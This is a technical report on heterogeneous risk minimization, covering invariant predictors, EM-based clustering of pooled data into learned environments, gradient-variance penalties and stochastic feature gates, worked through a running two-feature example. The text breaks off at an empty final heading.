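# Heterogeneous risk minimization and alternating environment discovery

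## Pooled data, environments and invariant predictors

Heterogeneous risk minimization (HRM) is a machine learning method for training a predictor on data from several sources when nobody has recorded which source each data point came from. It aims to produce a predictor that keeps working when the mix of sources changes or a new source appears. Liu, Hu and colleagues introduced it in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021).

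HRM alternates between two steps. The clustering step splits the data into groups that stand in for the unknown sources. The invariant learning step then trains a predictor on the features whose relation to the label is the same in every group. The clustering step uses the remaining features to split the data again.

### Average loss and unstable features

Most supervised learning uses empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the predictor f with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

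$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The usual justification for ERM assumes that test data follow the same distribution as training data. Under that assumption, a feature that predicts the label in training predicts it equally well at test, whatever the reason for the correlation. If the distribution shifts, whether the feature still predicts the label depends heavily on that reason.

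*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of photographs of cows and camels, in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network can reach a low training error by separating green landscapes from beige ones, but it then misclassifies cows on a sandy beach. Minimizing the average loss does not prevent the network from relying on the landscape, because the landscape is a good predictor in the training data.

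The way people prepare data makes the problem harder to notice. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The original NIST data came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled it so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling discards the information about what stays stable from one writer to the next. HRM is meant for datasets that have lost this information.

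### A running example

A small example with two features shows the effect in numbers. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The features S and V are also +1 or −1, and each is a noisy copy of Y. The data come from two sources, A and B.

| | Source A (75% of the data) | Source B (25%) | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| S agrees with Y | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| V agrees with Y | 96% | 32% | 80% |

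Given the label Y, the features S and V are independent, and errors are equally common for both values of Y. S is the invariant feature, since its relation to Y is the same in both sources, and V is the variant feature.

Now fit a least-squares predictor w_S·S + w_V·V to the pooled data. With ±1 coding, the correlation between a feature and the label is twice the agreement rate minus one, so S has correlation 0.4 with the label and V has 0.6. The correlation between S and V is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The weights solve

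$$w_S + 0.24\,w_V = 0.4, \qquad 0.24\,w_S + w_V = 0.6,$$

which gives about 0.27 on S and 0.53 on V. Because the weight on V is larger, the sign of the prediction always equals V, and S never changes the decision. The classifier is right 80% of the time on the pooled data. If V agrees with the label only 10% of the time at test, the same classifier is right 10% of the time. A classifier that uses S alone scores 70% in both cases, so it costs ten points of accuracy on the pooled data and gains sixty under the shift.

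Fitting the two sources separately shows that the weight on V changes sign, which pooling hides. The weights are about 0.07 on S and 0.89 on V in source A, and about 0.36 on S and −0.31 on V in source B. A regression on S alone has the coefficient 0.4 in both sources.

### Environments and the worst case

An environment is a source or condition that produced part of the data, with its own joint distribution of features and label. It could be a hospital, a country, a time period or a measuring device. In the example, A and B are environments, and so is the test condition in which V agrees with Y only 10% of the time.

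Work in this field usually states its goal as a worst case over environments:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \; \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y) \mid e]$$

Here 𝓔 is the set of all environments the predictor might be used in, including those absent from the training data. The objective therefore cannot be evaluated directly, and optimizing it requires some assumption about how the environments are related.

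One could minimize the largest loss over the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard regularity conditions, this amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments. It would work in the running example, because with about 28% of the weight on source A and 72% on source B, V agrees with the label half of the time and drops out of the regression. But such a weighting exists only because V agrees with the label more than half of the time in A and less than half in B. If the rate in source B were 60%, every reweighting would leave a positive coefficient on V, and the predictor would lose accuracy in environments where V usually disagreed with the label. Methods based on invariance aim to predict well outside the range of the training environments.

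### Invariance, sufficiency and the maximal invariant predictor

Write h(X) for any representation of the input: a single feature, a subset of features or some function of them. The representation is invariant if the distribution of the label given h(X) is the same in every environment:

$$P^{e}(Y \mid h(X)) = P^{e'}(Y \mid h(X)) \quad \text{for all } e, e' \in \mathcal{E}$$

The distribution of h(X) itself may change freely. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a paper on selecting the passages of a text that justify a prediction, gives an example with three binary features. X1 causes the label, X2 is an effect of the label, and X3 is related to the label only through X1 and X2. In the first environment, each feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. In the second, the share of cases with X1 = 1 rises from 50% to 60%, but no mechanism changes. The probability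 that the label is 1 stays at 90% when X1 = 1, but rises to about 92.6% when X2 = 1 and about 91.2% when X3 = 1. This shift is enough to single out X1 with unlimited data, but gaps of one to three percentage points would be hard to distinguish from noise with a few hundred examples.

An equivalent definition uses entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable in bits. A representation is invariant if knowing the environment E removes no further uncertainty about the label:

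$$H(Y \mid h(X)) = H(Y \mid h(X), E)$$

In the running example, the uncertainty about Y given S is 0.88 bits whether or not one knows the source. Given V, the uncertainty is 0.72 bits without the source and 0.41 bits with it.

The invariance set contains all representations that pass this test:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{E}} = \{\, h(X) : Y \perp E \mid h(X) \,\}$$

Its members need not be useful. S and V have four joint values, and going through every way of grouping them leaves three members: a constant, S itself, and the product S·V, which records whether the two features match each other. The constant and the product carry no information about the label. The definition therefore needs a second part. The maximal invariant predictor is the member of the invariance set with the most mutual information with the label, meaning the largest reduction in uncertainty about Y:

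$$\arg\max_{h(X) \in \mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{E}}} I(Y; h(X))$$

In the example this is S, with 0.12 bits. In the pooled data, V has 0.28 bits and the pair (S, V) has 0.35, so ERM uses both S and V. However, neither V nor the pair belongs to the set.

Liu and colleagues write Φ for the invariant features and Ψ for the variant ones. Besides invariance, they assume that Φ satisfies sufficiency, which means that the label equals a function of Φ plus noise that is independent of the whole input. Once Φ is known, nothing else in the input helps to predict the label. This assumption is strong, and the running example violates it because in source A the feature V helps considerably to predict Y even when S is known.

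An invariant feature h(X) also yields a predictor that solves the worst-case problem under a weaker condition, which Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) call controllability in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*. For every environment in 𝓔, there must be a modified version, also in 𝓔, in which the rest of the input adds no information about the label beyond h(X). In their example, a dog is photographed on grass. A photographer could recreate the same wind and light in front of a green screen in a studio, where the background would carry no information about the animal.

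In the running example, suppose 𝓔 contains an environment in which V agrees with Y half of the time. V is pure noise there, so no predictor can do better in that environment than the best one based on S. The predictor based on S has the same loss in every environment, so its worst-case loss equals its loss in this one, and no other predictor can have a lower worst case. The result still holds if 𝓔 contains A and B but not this environment, because mixing A and B in the proportions 28 to 72 produces it, and a predictor's loss on a mixture never exceeds the larger of its losses on A and B.

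Koyama and Yamaguchi point out that the breadth of 𝓔 matters. If every photograph shows an animal in its natural habitat, the background always helps, and a predictor that ignores it is no longer the best. If 𝓔 includes total darkness, the animal's appearance is no longer invariant either. Liu and colleagues deal with the narrow case by assuming that the relation between the variant features and the label can change arbitrarily across environments.

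### With and without environment labels

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, requires environment labels. It looks for a representation on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Taken literally, this puts one optimization problem inside another, so the practical version fixes the classifier at the number w = 1 and adds a penalty to the loss R^e of each environment:

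$$\min_{h} \; \sum_{e} \Big[ R^{e}(h) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^{e}(w \cdot h) \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

The penalty is zero when no small rescaling of the output would lower the loss in that environment. Arjovsky and colleagues tested the penalty on Colored MNIST, where a digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time. Its color matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% at test. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test; IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical version of IRM can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and can then generalize worse than ERM.

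In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) proposed EIIL, a method that infers the environments instead. It takes a fixed reference model, usually one trained by ERM, and splits the data points into two environments to maximize the IRM penalty for that model. It then trains a new model from scratch with an invariant learner on that split. In the running example, with a reference model that outputs V, one such split puts all points where V agrees with Y in one environment and the rest in the other. V is then always right in the first environment and never in the second, while S is right 70% of the time in both, so the invariant learner's objective favors dropping V.

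On Colored MNIST, EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the supplied environment labels. But EIIL depends on what its reference model learns. When Creager and colleagues lowered the label noise below 10%, shape became a better predictor than color, so the ERM reference model learned shape. EIIL then failed because it split the data by shape, the feature the final model should keep. ZIN, a 2022 method described in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025), learns the partition from auxiliary information about each data point, so it helps only where that information has been collected.

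### Environment labels that are too coarse

Supplied labels do not settle the matter either. A representation that is invariant across all environments in 𝓔 is also invariant across any subset of them, and the training environments are a subset. Every member of the full invariance set therefore belongs to the training set's version of it, and the training environments can only give a larger invariance set:

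$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{E}} \subseteq \mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{E}_{tr}}$$

The surplus members are dangerous because one of them may carry the most information about the label. An extreme case is a random split of the pooled data in the running example. V agrees with Y 80% of the time in both halves, so the pair (S, V) passes the test, and the maximal invariant predictor for this split is the predictor ERM would find.

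Liu and colleagues give a less obvious example that uses photographs of cats and dogs. Each photograph has three features: the animal, the background (water or grass) and the photographer's signature (Irma or Eric).

| Environment | Cat photographs | Dog photographs |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | water, Irma | grass, Eric |
| e2 | grass, Eric | water, Irma |
| e3 | water, Eric | grass, Irma |
| e4 | grass, Irma | water, Eric |
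| e5 | 90% as in e1, 10% as in e2 | 90% as in e1, 10% as in e2 |
| e6 | 90% as in e3, 10% as in e4 | 90% as in e3, 10% as in e4 |

Suppose the training data are labeled e5 and e6. Irma's signature goes with cats 90% of the time in e5 and 10% of the time in e6, so comparing the two shows that the signature is unstable. A water background goes with cats 90% of the time in both, so the comparison gives no reason to exclude it. Splitting e5 into e1 and e2, and e6 into e3 and e4, would show that the background's association with cats also reverses.

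The example works only if the animal feature predicts the label imperfectly, say because many of the photographs are blurred. In the table, the animal feature determines the label completely, so adding the background changes nothing. The two features together pass the invariance test even across all six environments, and they give the same predictions as the animal feature alone. If the animal feature is instead right 70% of the time, like S, the best predictor for e5 and e6 follows the background. That predictor is right 90% of the time in both, but wrong on every photograph in e2 and e4.

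### The circular problem

Liu and colleagues measure heterogeneity by the size of the invariance set, with a smaller set meaning more heterogeneous environments. They define the task of HRM as generating environments with the smallest set and learning a predictor that is invariant across them. However, size cannot be the only criterion for choosing a split. If the running example is split by whether S agrees with Y, S is right 100% of the time in one part and never in the other, while V stays at 80% in both. The learner would then drop S and keep V. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting a dataset on arbitrary variables can destroy the invariance of interest. A useful split has to change the relation between V and Y without changing the relation between S and Y.

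Making such a split deliberately requires knowing which features are variant, but finding those features requires environments in which their relation to the label differs. HRM tries to break this circular dependency by alternating between clustering and invariant learning. In the first round it has no candidate for the variant features V, so the clustering step uses all features and fits a mixture likelihood that groups points by how those features predict the label. The invariant learning step then penalizes differences in the loss gradient between groups to produce a first guess at the invariant features S. The remaining features become the first guess at V, and the second clustering step uses only those features.

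Liu and colleagues argue that the feedback is positive, because better environments exclude more of the variant features from the predictor, and a cleaner set of variant features gives better environments. The same loop can reinforce a mistake. If the first split happens to follow S, the learning step keeps V and passes S to the clustering step, and the next split will follow S more closely. The pooled data in the running example cannot rule this out, since a single source in which V agrees with Y 80% of the time would produce the same frequencies.

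## Clustering data points into environments

The clustering step splits the pooled data into K learned environments, using the labels and the features currently classified as variant. In the first round, all features are classified as variant.

### Regression models as cluster centers

K-means represents each cluster by a center in feature space and assigns every data point to the nearest center, so points in the same cluster have similar features. HRM needs clusters whose points share a relation between V and the label, so Liu and colleagues use a regression model f_j as the center of cluster j. The model predicts the label from V, and a data point fits the cluster well if the prediction error is small. Two points can fit the same cluster even if they are far apart in feature space.

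Each center allows for Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. Under cluster j, a label y has the following density at a point with variant features v:

$$h_j(v, y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma} \exp\left(-\frac{(y - f_j(v))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Cluster j also has a weight q_j, which is its share of the data, and the weights sum to one. The clustering step looks for the models and weights that make the observed labels most likely:

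$$\min_{f,\,q} \; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} q_j\, h_j(v_i, y_i)$$

Statisticians call this model a mixture of regressions. According to *Estimating the Coefficients of a Mixture of Two Linear Regressions* (2017), its usual purpose is to model populations with several unobserved groups that differ in how the input relates to the response.

### Fitting the mixture with EM

Fitting the models requires knowing which points belong to which cluster, and sorting the points requires the models. Expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between the two. The first half of an update computes the probability that point i belongs to cluster j under the current models:

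$$r_{ij} = \frac{q_j\, h_j(v_i, y_i)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} q_l\, h_l(v_i, y_i)}$$

The second half refits every cluster. The new weight is the average of these probabilities, and the new model minimizes the squared error, with each point counted in proportion to its probability:

$$q_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_{ij}, \qquad f_j = \arg\min_f \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_{ij}\,(y_i - f(v_i))^2$$

*Unsupervised learning of regression mixture models with unknown number of components* (2014) gives the same weighted least-squares update as the standard one for regression mixtures. For a single feature and no intercept, the model is a slope b_j, and the solution is

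$$b_j = \frac{\sum_i r_{ij}\, v_i\, y_i}{\sum_i r_{ij}\, v_i^2}$$

The clusters have to start with different models. If they all start with the same one, every point has the same membership probabilities, each refit returns the regression for the pooled data, and the clusters never separate.

When EM stops, HRM assigns each point to a learned environment at random, using the probabilities r_ij. The code that Liu and colleagues released uses a simpler method, without σ or the weights q_j. In *Frontend.py*, each point starts in a random cluster. The code then repeatedly fits a linear regression to each cluster and moves each point to the cluster whose regression has the smallest absolute error for that point. It stops once 250 or fewer points change cluster in a pass. In a simulation with 2,000 training points, that is up to one point in eight, so the clusters may not have settled. In the notes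 that accompany the code, Liu treats the clustering method as replaceable and warns that it is not guaranteed to converge.

### One update on the running example

Suppose V is the only input, as it would be after a successful first round, and two clusters start with slopes of +0.5 and −0.5, equal weights and σ = 0.5. We only need to consider two kinds of data point, because flipping the signs of both V and Y doesn't change the squared error.

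| | Share of the data | Squared error, cluster 1 | Squared error, cluster 2 | Probability of cluster 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V agrees with Y | 80% | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.982 |
| V disagrees with Y | 20% | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.018 |

The squared errors differ by 2 and 2σ² is 0.5, so a point where V agrees with Y is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely under cluster 1 as under cluster 2. This gives the probability of 0.982. The refitted slopes are

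$$b_1 = \frac{0.8 \times 0.982 - 0.2 \times 0.018}{0.8 \times 0.982 + 0.2 \times 0.018} \approx 0.99, \qquad b_2 = \frac{0.8 \times 0.018 - 0.2 \times 0.982}{0.8 \times 0.018 + 0.2 \times 0.982} \approx -0.86$$

and the new weights are 0.79 and 0.21. The second slope is further from its limit of −1 because points where V agrees are four times as common. Even a 1.8% share of them pulls noticeably on the smaller cluster. A second update gives slopes of about 0.999 and −0.998.

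*Characterizing Evolution in Expectation-Maximization Estimates for Overspecified Mixed Linear Regression* (2025) gives tanh(yvθ/σ²) as the difference between a point's two membership probabilities when the clusters have slopes θ and −θ and equal weights. For a point where V agrees, this is tanh(2) = 0.964, which matches the difference here, 0.982 − 0.018. If the slopes had to stay opposite and the weights equal, the update would give slopes of +0.964 and −0.964. HRM fits each slope separately, so the larger cluster's slope ends up closer to 1 and the smaller cluster's slope further from −1.

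### Learned environments and true sources

EM finds two clusters, one where V agrees with Y and one where V disagrees with Y. These clusters overlap with sources A and B but are not identical to them. The table does not account for the few points misplaced by random assignment.

| | Source A | Source B | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 75% | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| Points from source A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 15% |
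| V agrees with Y | 96% | 32% | 100% | 0% |
| S agrees with Y | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The clustering step cannot recover A and B from the data. It has only one label per point, and a pooled agreement rate of 80% fits many mixtures: 75% of the data at 96% and 25% at 32%, 80% at 100% and 20% at zero, or a single source at 80%. With a small σ, the likelihood is highest for the mixture in which each cluster predicts its own labels without error.

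The split still works for the invariant learning step because the relation between V and the label reverses from one cluster to the other, while that of S stays the same, as in the split that EIIL can make with a reference model that outputs V. The invariance set for these two clusters has the same three members as the set for A and B, namely a constant, S and S·V, so S is still the maximal invariant predictor. Creager and colleagues prove a related result, that a representation that ignores a spurious feature satisfies the invariance constraint when the data are split by whether the label and that feature agree. They also show that the environments supplied with Colored MNIST are not the most informative ones for learning to ignore color. Learned environments can thus be more useful than true ones, because they can separate points that a real source mixes. The follow-up paper *Kernelized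 Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced KerHRM, likewise requires only that the relation between V and the label vary across the learned environments.

This result depends on S and V making independent errors. If S tended to be wrong on the same points as V, its agreement rate would be lower in cluster 2 than in cluster 1, even if it were 70% in both true sources. The invariant learning step could then reject S.

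The clusters are also not evidence that the data came from several sources, since a single source can produce the same clusters. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, warn that a fitted class is not necessarily a distinct population, and that a clustering algorithm will partition even a homogeneous population. They add that such a class may not be a stable label for future units. In HRM, a new point cannot be assigned to a cluster until its label is known, because the assignment depends on how well the model predicted that label. This is harmless at test time because the final predictor does not use the environment.

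### Why clustering on the inputs does not work

Running k-means on S and V with two clusters gives two equally good solutions, a split by V and a split by S. The split by V puts all points where V = +1 in one cluster and all points where V = −1 in the other. V is constant within each cluster, so the cluster adds no information about the label once V is known, and V passes the invariance test. S fails the test because, among points with S = +1, the label is +1 about 90% of the time in the first cluster and 37% of the time in the second. The invariant learning step would therefore keep V, the variant feature, and reject S, the invariant one.

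Any split that depends only on the inputs has a similar problem. If the environment is a function of X, then X already contains it, and knowing the environment cannot reduce the uncertainty about the label any further:

$$H(Y \mid X, E(X)) = H(Y \mid X)$$

The complete input therefore always belongs to the invariance set, and no representation carries more information about the label. With enough data and a flexible model, the maximal invariant predictor for such a split is the one ERM would find. To exclude V, the split must also depend on the label. Bi and colleagues likewise note that in subgroup analysis generally, clusters that differ in their inputs need not matter for an outcome.

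### The first round, with S among the inputs

In round one, S is also an input, so each cluster has a slope for S and a slope for V. Two splits now fit the data perfectly. The clusters can predict V and −V, as before, or S and −S. With σ = 0.5, EM can end at either split, depending on where it starts.

The likelihood is higher for the split by V. Neither split leaves any prediction error, so the comparison comes down to the cluster weights, and the average log-likelihood per point, apart from a shared constant, is

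$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 \approx -0.61$$

for V and S respectively. The likelihood thus favors the feature with the more lopsided agreement rate. In this example that is V, the right choice, but only because V predicts the label better than S in the pooled data. Whether the relation is stable across A and B does not enter the calculation. If S were right 85% of the time, the split by S would have the higher likelihood. EIIL has the same weakness.

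When the label is binary, adding an intercept to the models creates a third perfect split, which divides the data by the label itself. One cluster's model always predicts +1 and the other's always predicts −1. This split has an even lower likelihood, −0.69, but EM can also stop there. No representation then passes the invariance test, because the label is constant within each cluster and differs between them.

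From round two on, the clustering step should leave S out, and Liu and colleagues prove that this increases the distance between the true sources. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ. In the running example, the label's distribution in source A diverges from that in source B by 1.17 bits given both features and by 1.36 bits given V alone. The proof assumes that invariant features add at least as much information when a model from one environment predicts in another as when it predicts in its own. The result does not guarantee that EM will separate the sources.

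### Which new environments help

Liu and colleagues base the clustering step on a theorem about adding an environment to a set of environments with maximal invariant predictor Φ̂. If the label has the same distribution given Φ̂ in the new environment as in the existing ones, the invariance set does not change. A new environment is therefore useful only if it changes the relation between the label and Φ̂, the current best predictor.

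For example, in the cat and dog photographs with blurred animals, the best predictor for e5 and e6 follows the background, which gives the right label 90% of the time in both. Adding a third collection with the same 90% rate would not rule out this predictor, however much the signatures varied, but adding one in which most cats stand on grass would.

As stated, however, the theorem is false. Take sources A and B, with S as the maximal invariant predictor, and add an environment in which S = +1 in 80% of cases instead of 50%. Nothing else changes: S is still right 70% of the time for each of its values, and V depends on the label as it does in source A. The relation between S and the label is the same in all three environments, so the theorem's condition holds. The share of positive labels, though, is now

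$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

compared with 0.5 in A and B. A constant representation is invariant only if this share is the same everywhere, so the constant leaves the invariance set. The product S·V leaves it too, because the label is positive in 79% of cases where S and V match in the new environment and in 50% of such cases in A and B. The set shrinks from three members to one. The published proof misses this because it simply asserts that the new environment cannot exclude any member, which is what it should show.

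The rule does hold for the predictor itself. A new environment can only remove members from the invariance set, and by the theorem's condition it does not remove Φ̂. Since Φ̂ carried the most information about the label in the larger set, it also does so in the smaller one, provided the information is measured on the same data. This weaker statement is enough for HRM's purposes. In the example, the invariance set lost two members but the best predictor stayed the same, so the size of the set is a poor measure of useful heterogeneity.

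Liu and colleagues decide what to cluster on by combining their assumptions with the theorem, which gives a necessary condition for a useful environment. They assume that the relation between S and the label is the same in all true environments, so only a change in the relation between V and the label can rule out a predictor that uses V. They therefore look for environments across which the relation between V and the label varies as much as possible. But the assumption doesn't cover learned environments, which depend on the labels. The split by S in the first round shows that the relation between S and the label can also change across learned environments.

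### The noise width and the number of clusters

The noise width σ sets how large a prediction error must be before the clustering step assigns two points to different clusters. In the first update above, a point where V agrees goes to cluster 1 with probability 0.98 at σ = 0.5, but 0.73 at σ = 1. As σ approaches zero, each point goes to the cluster with the smaller error, as in the released code.

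The KerHRM paper, which uses the same mixture, rewrites the clustering objective in a form that makes this trade-off explicit:

$$\min \; I(\text{point}; \text{cluster}) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(y - f_j(v))^2\big] + \text{constant}$$

The first term is the mutual information between points and clusters, which is zero when all points have the same membership probabilities and grows as the assignments become more definite. The second is the average squared error, which has more weight when σ is small. In the running example with V as the input, splitting by whether V agrees with Y gives a mutual information of 0.50 and no error. Using the pooled slope of 0.6 for both clusters reduces the mutual information to zero but leaves a mean squared error of 0.64. At σ = 0.5 that error adds 1.28 to the objective, so the split is better. At σ = 1 it adds only 0.32, and the best solution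 has two identical clusters. The clustering step then finds no heterogeneity, although V behaves very differently in A and B.

HRM keeps σ fixed while EM fits the models and the weights. If EM also estimated σ in this example, the likelihood would grow without limit as σ shrank to zero, because the perfect split leaves no error.

The number of clusters K limits how many different relations the clustering step can separate. With K = 1, there are no environments to compare, so the invariant learning step has no basis for rejecting V. Two clusters are enough for one variant feature like V, but they can miss a second one. Suppose another variant feature W is also right 80% of the time in the pooled data, with errors independent of those of V. After a split by V, W is still right 80% of the time in both clusters, so it looks invariant and stays in the predictor. The next round would then cluster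 on V alone and find the same split.

Three clusters allow a better fit to V and W. V is always right in one cluster, W is always right in another, and both are wrong in a small third cluster. The average log-likelihood rises from about −0.50 to −0.39, and the agreement rates of both features now differ between clusters. However, more clusters leave fewer points in each, which makes chance differences larger and can cause the invariant learning step to reject a stable feature. In one simulation with KerHRM, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy changed little between two and five clusters.

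## Learning an invariant predictor and feeding it back

The invariant learning step trains one predictor on all the learned environments and decides which features it may use. Liu and colleagues minimize the sum of three terms:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\mu}\; \mathbb{E}_{e}\big[L^{e}\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\operatorname{trace}\big(\operatorname{Var}_{e}(\nabla_\theta L^{e})\big) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i} P(m_i > 0)$$

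The first term is the loss averaged over the learned environments. The second term, the gradient variance penalty, takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the predictor's weights θ in each environment, computes the variance of each component across environments, and adds up these variances. The third term is α times the number of features the predictor is expected to use. The predictor's input is M ⊙ X, where each feature is multiplied by its own mask value m_i between 0 and 1. The parameters μ control the mask.

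### Where the penalty comes from

Koyama and Yamaguchi derived the penalty from the definition of invariance, which requires the label's distribution given the representation to be the same in every environment. To measure how far one environment departs from the rest, they start from a shared model with weights θ and take a small gradient step of size η on that environment's loss. They also take a step of the same size from θ on the average loss over all environments. The penalty approximates the KL divergence between the two resulting models.

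Write g_e for the gradient in environment e and ḡ for the average gradient. To first order, a step along the environment's own gradient lowers its loss by η‖g_e‖², and a step along the average gradient lowers it by η g_e·ḡ. The mean difference is

$$\eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_e\lVert g_e\rVert^2 - \lVert \bar g\rVert^2\big) = \eta\,\operatorname{trace}\big(\operatorname{Var}_e(g_e)\big)$$

The penalty is therefore large when separate predictors would fit the environments better than a shared one.

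For an invariant predictor, this advantage disappears. Suppose the model uses only the invariant features S and outputs the mean of Y given S. With squared loss, its gradient in environment e is

$$g_e = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(S))\,\nabla_\theta f(S) \mid e\big]$$

For each value of S, the errors Y − f(S) average to zero in every environment, because the relation between S and Y is the same everywhere. All the gradients are then zero, even if some values of S are more common in one environment than in another.

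This argument requires a model that can represent the mean of Y given S. A straight line fitted to a curved relation leaves errors that depend on S, so the gradients can differ between environments just because the distribution of S differs. Liu and colleagues deliberately create this situation in their simulations by using a linear predictor for a label that depends on a product of three features.

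The argument also assumes that θ contains no weights for the other features.

### Why a weight of zero is not enough

In the running example, the two clusters "V agrees" and "V disagrees" have equal weight. The method should find the predictor 0.4·S, which puts zero weight on V. The squared-loss gradients of this predictor are as follows.

| | V agrees | V disagrees | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
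| Gradient for the weight on S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient for the weight on V, V unmasked | −1.68 | +1.68 | 2.82 |
| Gradient for the weight on V, V masked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient for V is −2 times the average of V(Y − 0.4·S). In the first cluster V equals Y, so V·Y averages 1 and V·S averages 0.4, which gives −2(1 − 0.16) = −1.68. In the second cluster V equals −Y and both averages change sign.

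The penalty is 2.82 even though the predictor doesn't use V. A gradient measures how the loss would change if a weight changed slightly, and a small weight on V would lower the loss in one cluster and raise it in the other.

For arbitrary weights, the unmasked penalty in this example is

$$4\,(1 - 0.4\,w_S)^2 + 0.64\,w_V^2$$

which is zero only at w_S = 2.5 and w_V = 0. The predictor 2.5·S has a mean squared error of 5.25, far worse than the 0.84 of 0.4·S or the 1.00 of always predicting zero. A strong penalty without a mask would thus drop V but inflate the weight on S.

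Koyama and Yamaguchi show the same effect in a linear example, which they credit to one of the IRM paper's authors. The feature X1 causes Y, and X2 is an effect of Y whose strength depends on the environment. The right weights are 1 and 0, but the penalty vanishes at 2 and 0. Their algorithm corrects for this by taking one gradient step on the average loss before it predicts. A step of size 0.5 moves the weight on X1 from 2 to 1. In the running example, the same step moves the weight on S from 2.5 to 0.4.

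HRM and the version of the algorithm in *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) omit this step. HRM uses the mask instead. A mask value m on V multiplies the gradient for V by m and the gradient's variance by m², so at 0.4·S a mask value of 0.5 reduces the penalty from 2.82 to 0.71, and a value of 0 reduces it to zero. For linear models, Liu and colleagues use an approximation that multiplies each variance by its mask value, squares the results and adds them. This gives 7.97 instead of 2.82 when m is 1, and still gives zero when m is 0.

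### How well the penalty works without the mask

Koyama and Yamaguchi tested their full algorithm, with the extra gradient step and no mask, on Colored MNIST. Its accuracy in the worst environment was 62.0%, compared with 59.2% for IRM and 17.2% for ERM. In a harder version, they added a blue channel and flipped the label 25% of the time when blue is off and 75% of the time when it is on. A predictor that uses only the digit's shape can be right as little as 25% of the time, so a good predictor has to combine shape with the blue channel and ignore red and green. Their algorithm reached 59.4%, IRM 43.0% and ERM 17.6%.

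The results on a set of small linear problems were more mixed. On one problem, the algorithm's test error with five training environments was 0.36, about the same as ERM's 0.37. With ten environments, its error was 0.03 and ERM's was 0.06. The five-environment result is more relevant to HRM, which often has only a few learned environments to compare, although HRM can form environments that differ sharply.

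The penalty also requires accurate gradients. Koyama and Yamaguchi could not train a good predictor with small batches, because sampling noise makes the gradients differ even when the environments do not. In the running example, with V masked and the weight on S at 0.4, the true penalty is zero. The estimated penalty averages about 0.08 when each gradient is computed from 20 points per cluster, and about 0.002 with 1,000 points. Koyama and Yamaguchi therefore computed every gradient on the full training data, which kept them from using larger image datasets. Full batches are practical for the tables of a few thousand rows on which Liu and colleagues tested HRM.

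### A mask made of random gates

Finding the best mask by trying every combination of features would take 2^d attempts for d features. Gradient descent cannot search over masks of zeros and ones directly either, since the number of selected features changes in jumps. HRM borrows a solution from Yamada, Lindenbaum and colleagues, in *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018), who wanted to select input features while training a neural network. They give each feature a gate with a random opening:

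$$m_i = \max\{0, \min\{1, \mu_i + \varepsilon_i\}\}, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2)$$

The noise is redrawn during training, while gradient descent adjusts μ_i. The HRM paper writes σ for the width of this noise, but this report uses τ to avoid confusion with the noise width in the clustering step.

A gate is open, at least partly, when μ_i + ε_i is above zero. With F as the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the expected number of open gates is

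$$\sum_i P(m_i > 0) = \sum_i F(\mu_i/\tau)$$

This is a smooth function of μ, so gradient descent can reduce it without sampling. With τ = 0.5, a gate is open with probability 0.98 at μ = 1, 0.84 at μ = 0.5, 0.50 at μ = 0 and 0.16 at μ = −0.5. If S has μ = 1 and V has μ = −0.5, the expected number of open gates is 1.14.

Yamada and colleagues start every gate at μ = 0.5 and recommend a noise width of τ = 0.5. This width makes the penalty steepest at the starting value of μ, so irrelevant features are pushed strongly toward zero from the start. They chose Gaussian noise over the logistic noise used in earlier gates because the logistic distribution has heavier tails. Its occasional large values made the gradients erratic, and repeated runs selected different features.

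After training, the noise is dropped, and the mask value becomes max{0, min{1, μ_i}}. On synthetic data, Yamada and colleagues saw these values settle at zero or one. When the features predicted the label only weakly, waiting for the gates to settle could cause overfitting, so they suggest stopping early and applying a cutoff such as 0.5. *GRAFT* (2026), a method for predicting survival times, uses the same gates and also drops the noise at test time.

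### Choosing the mask in the running example

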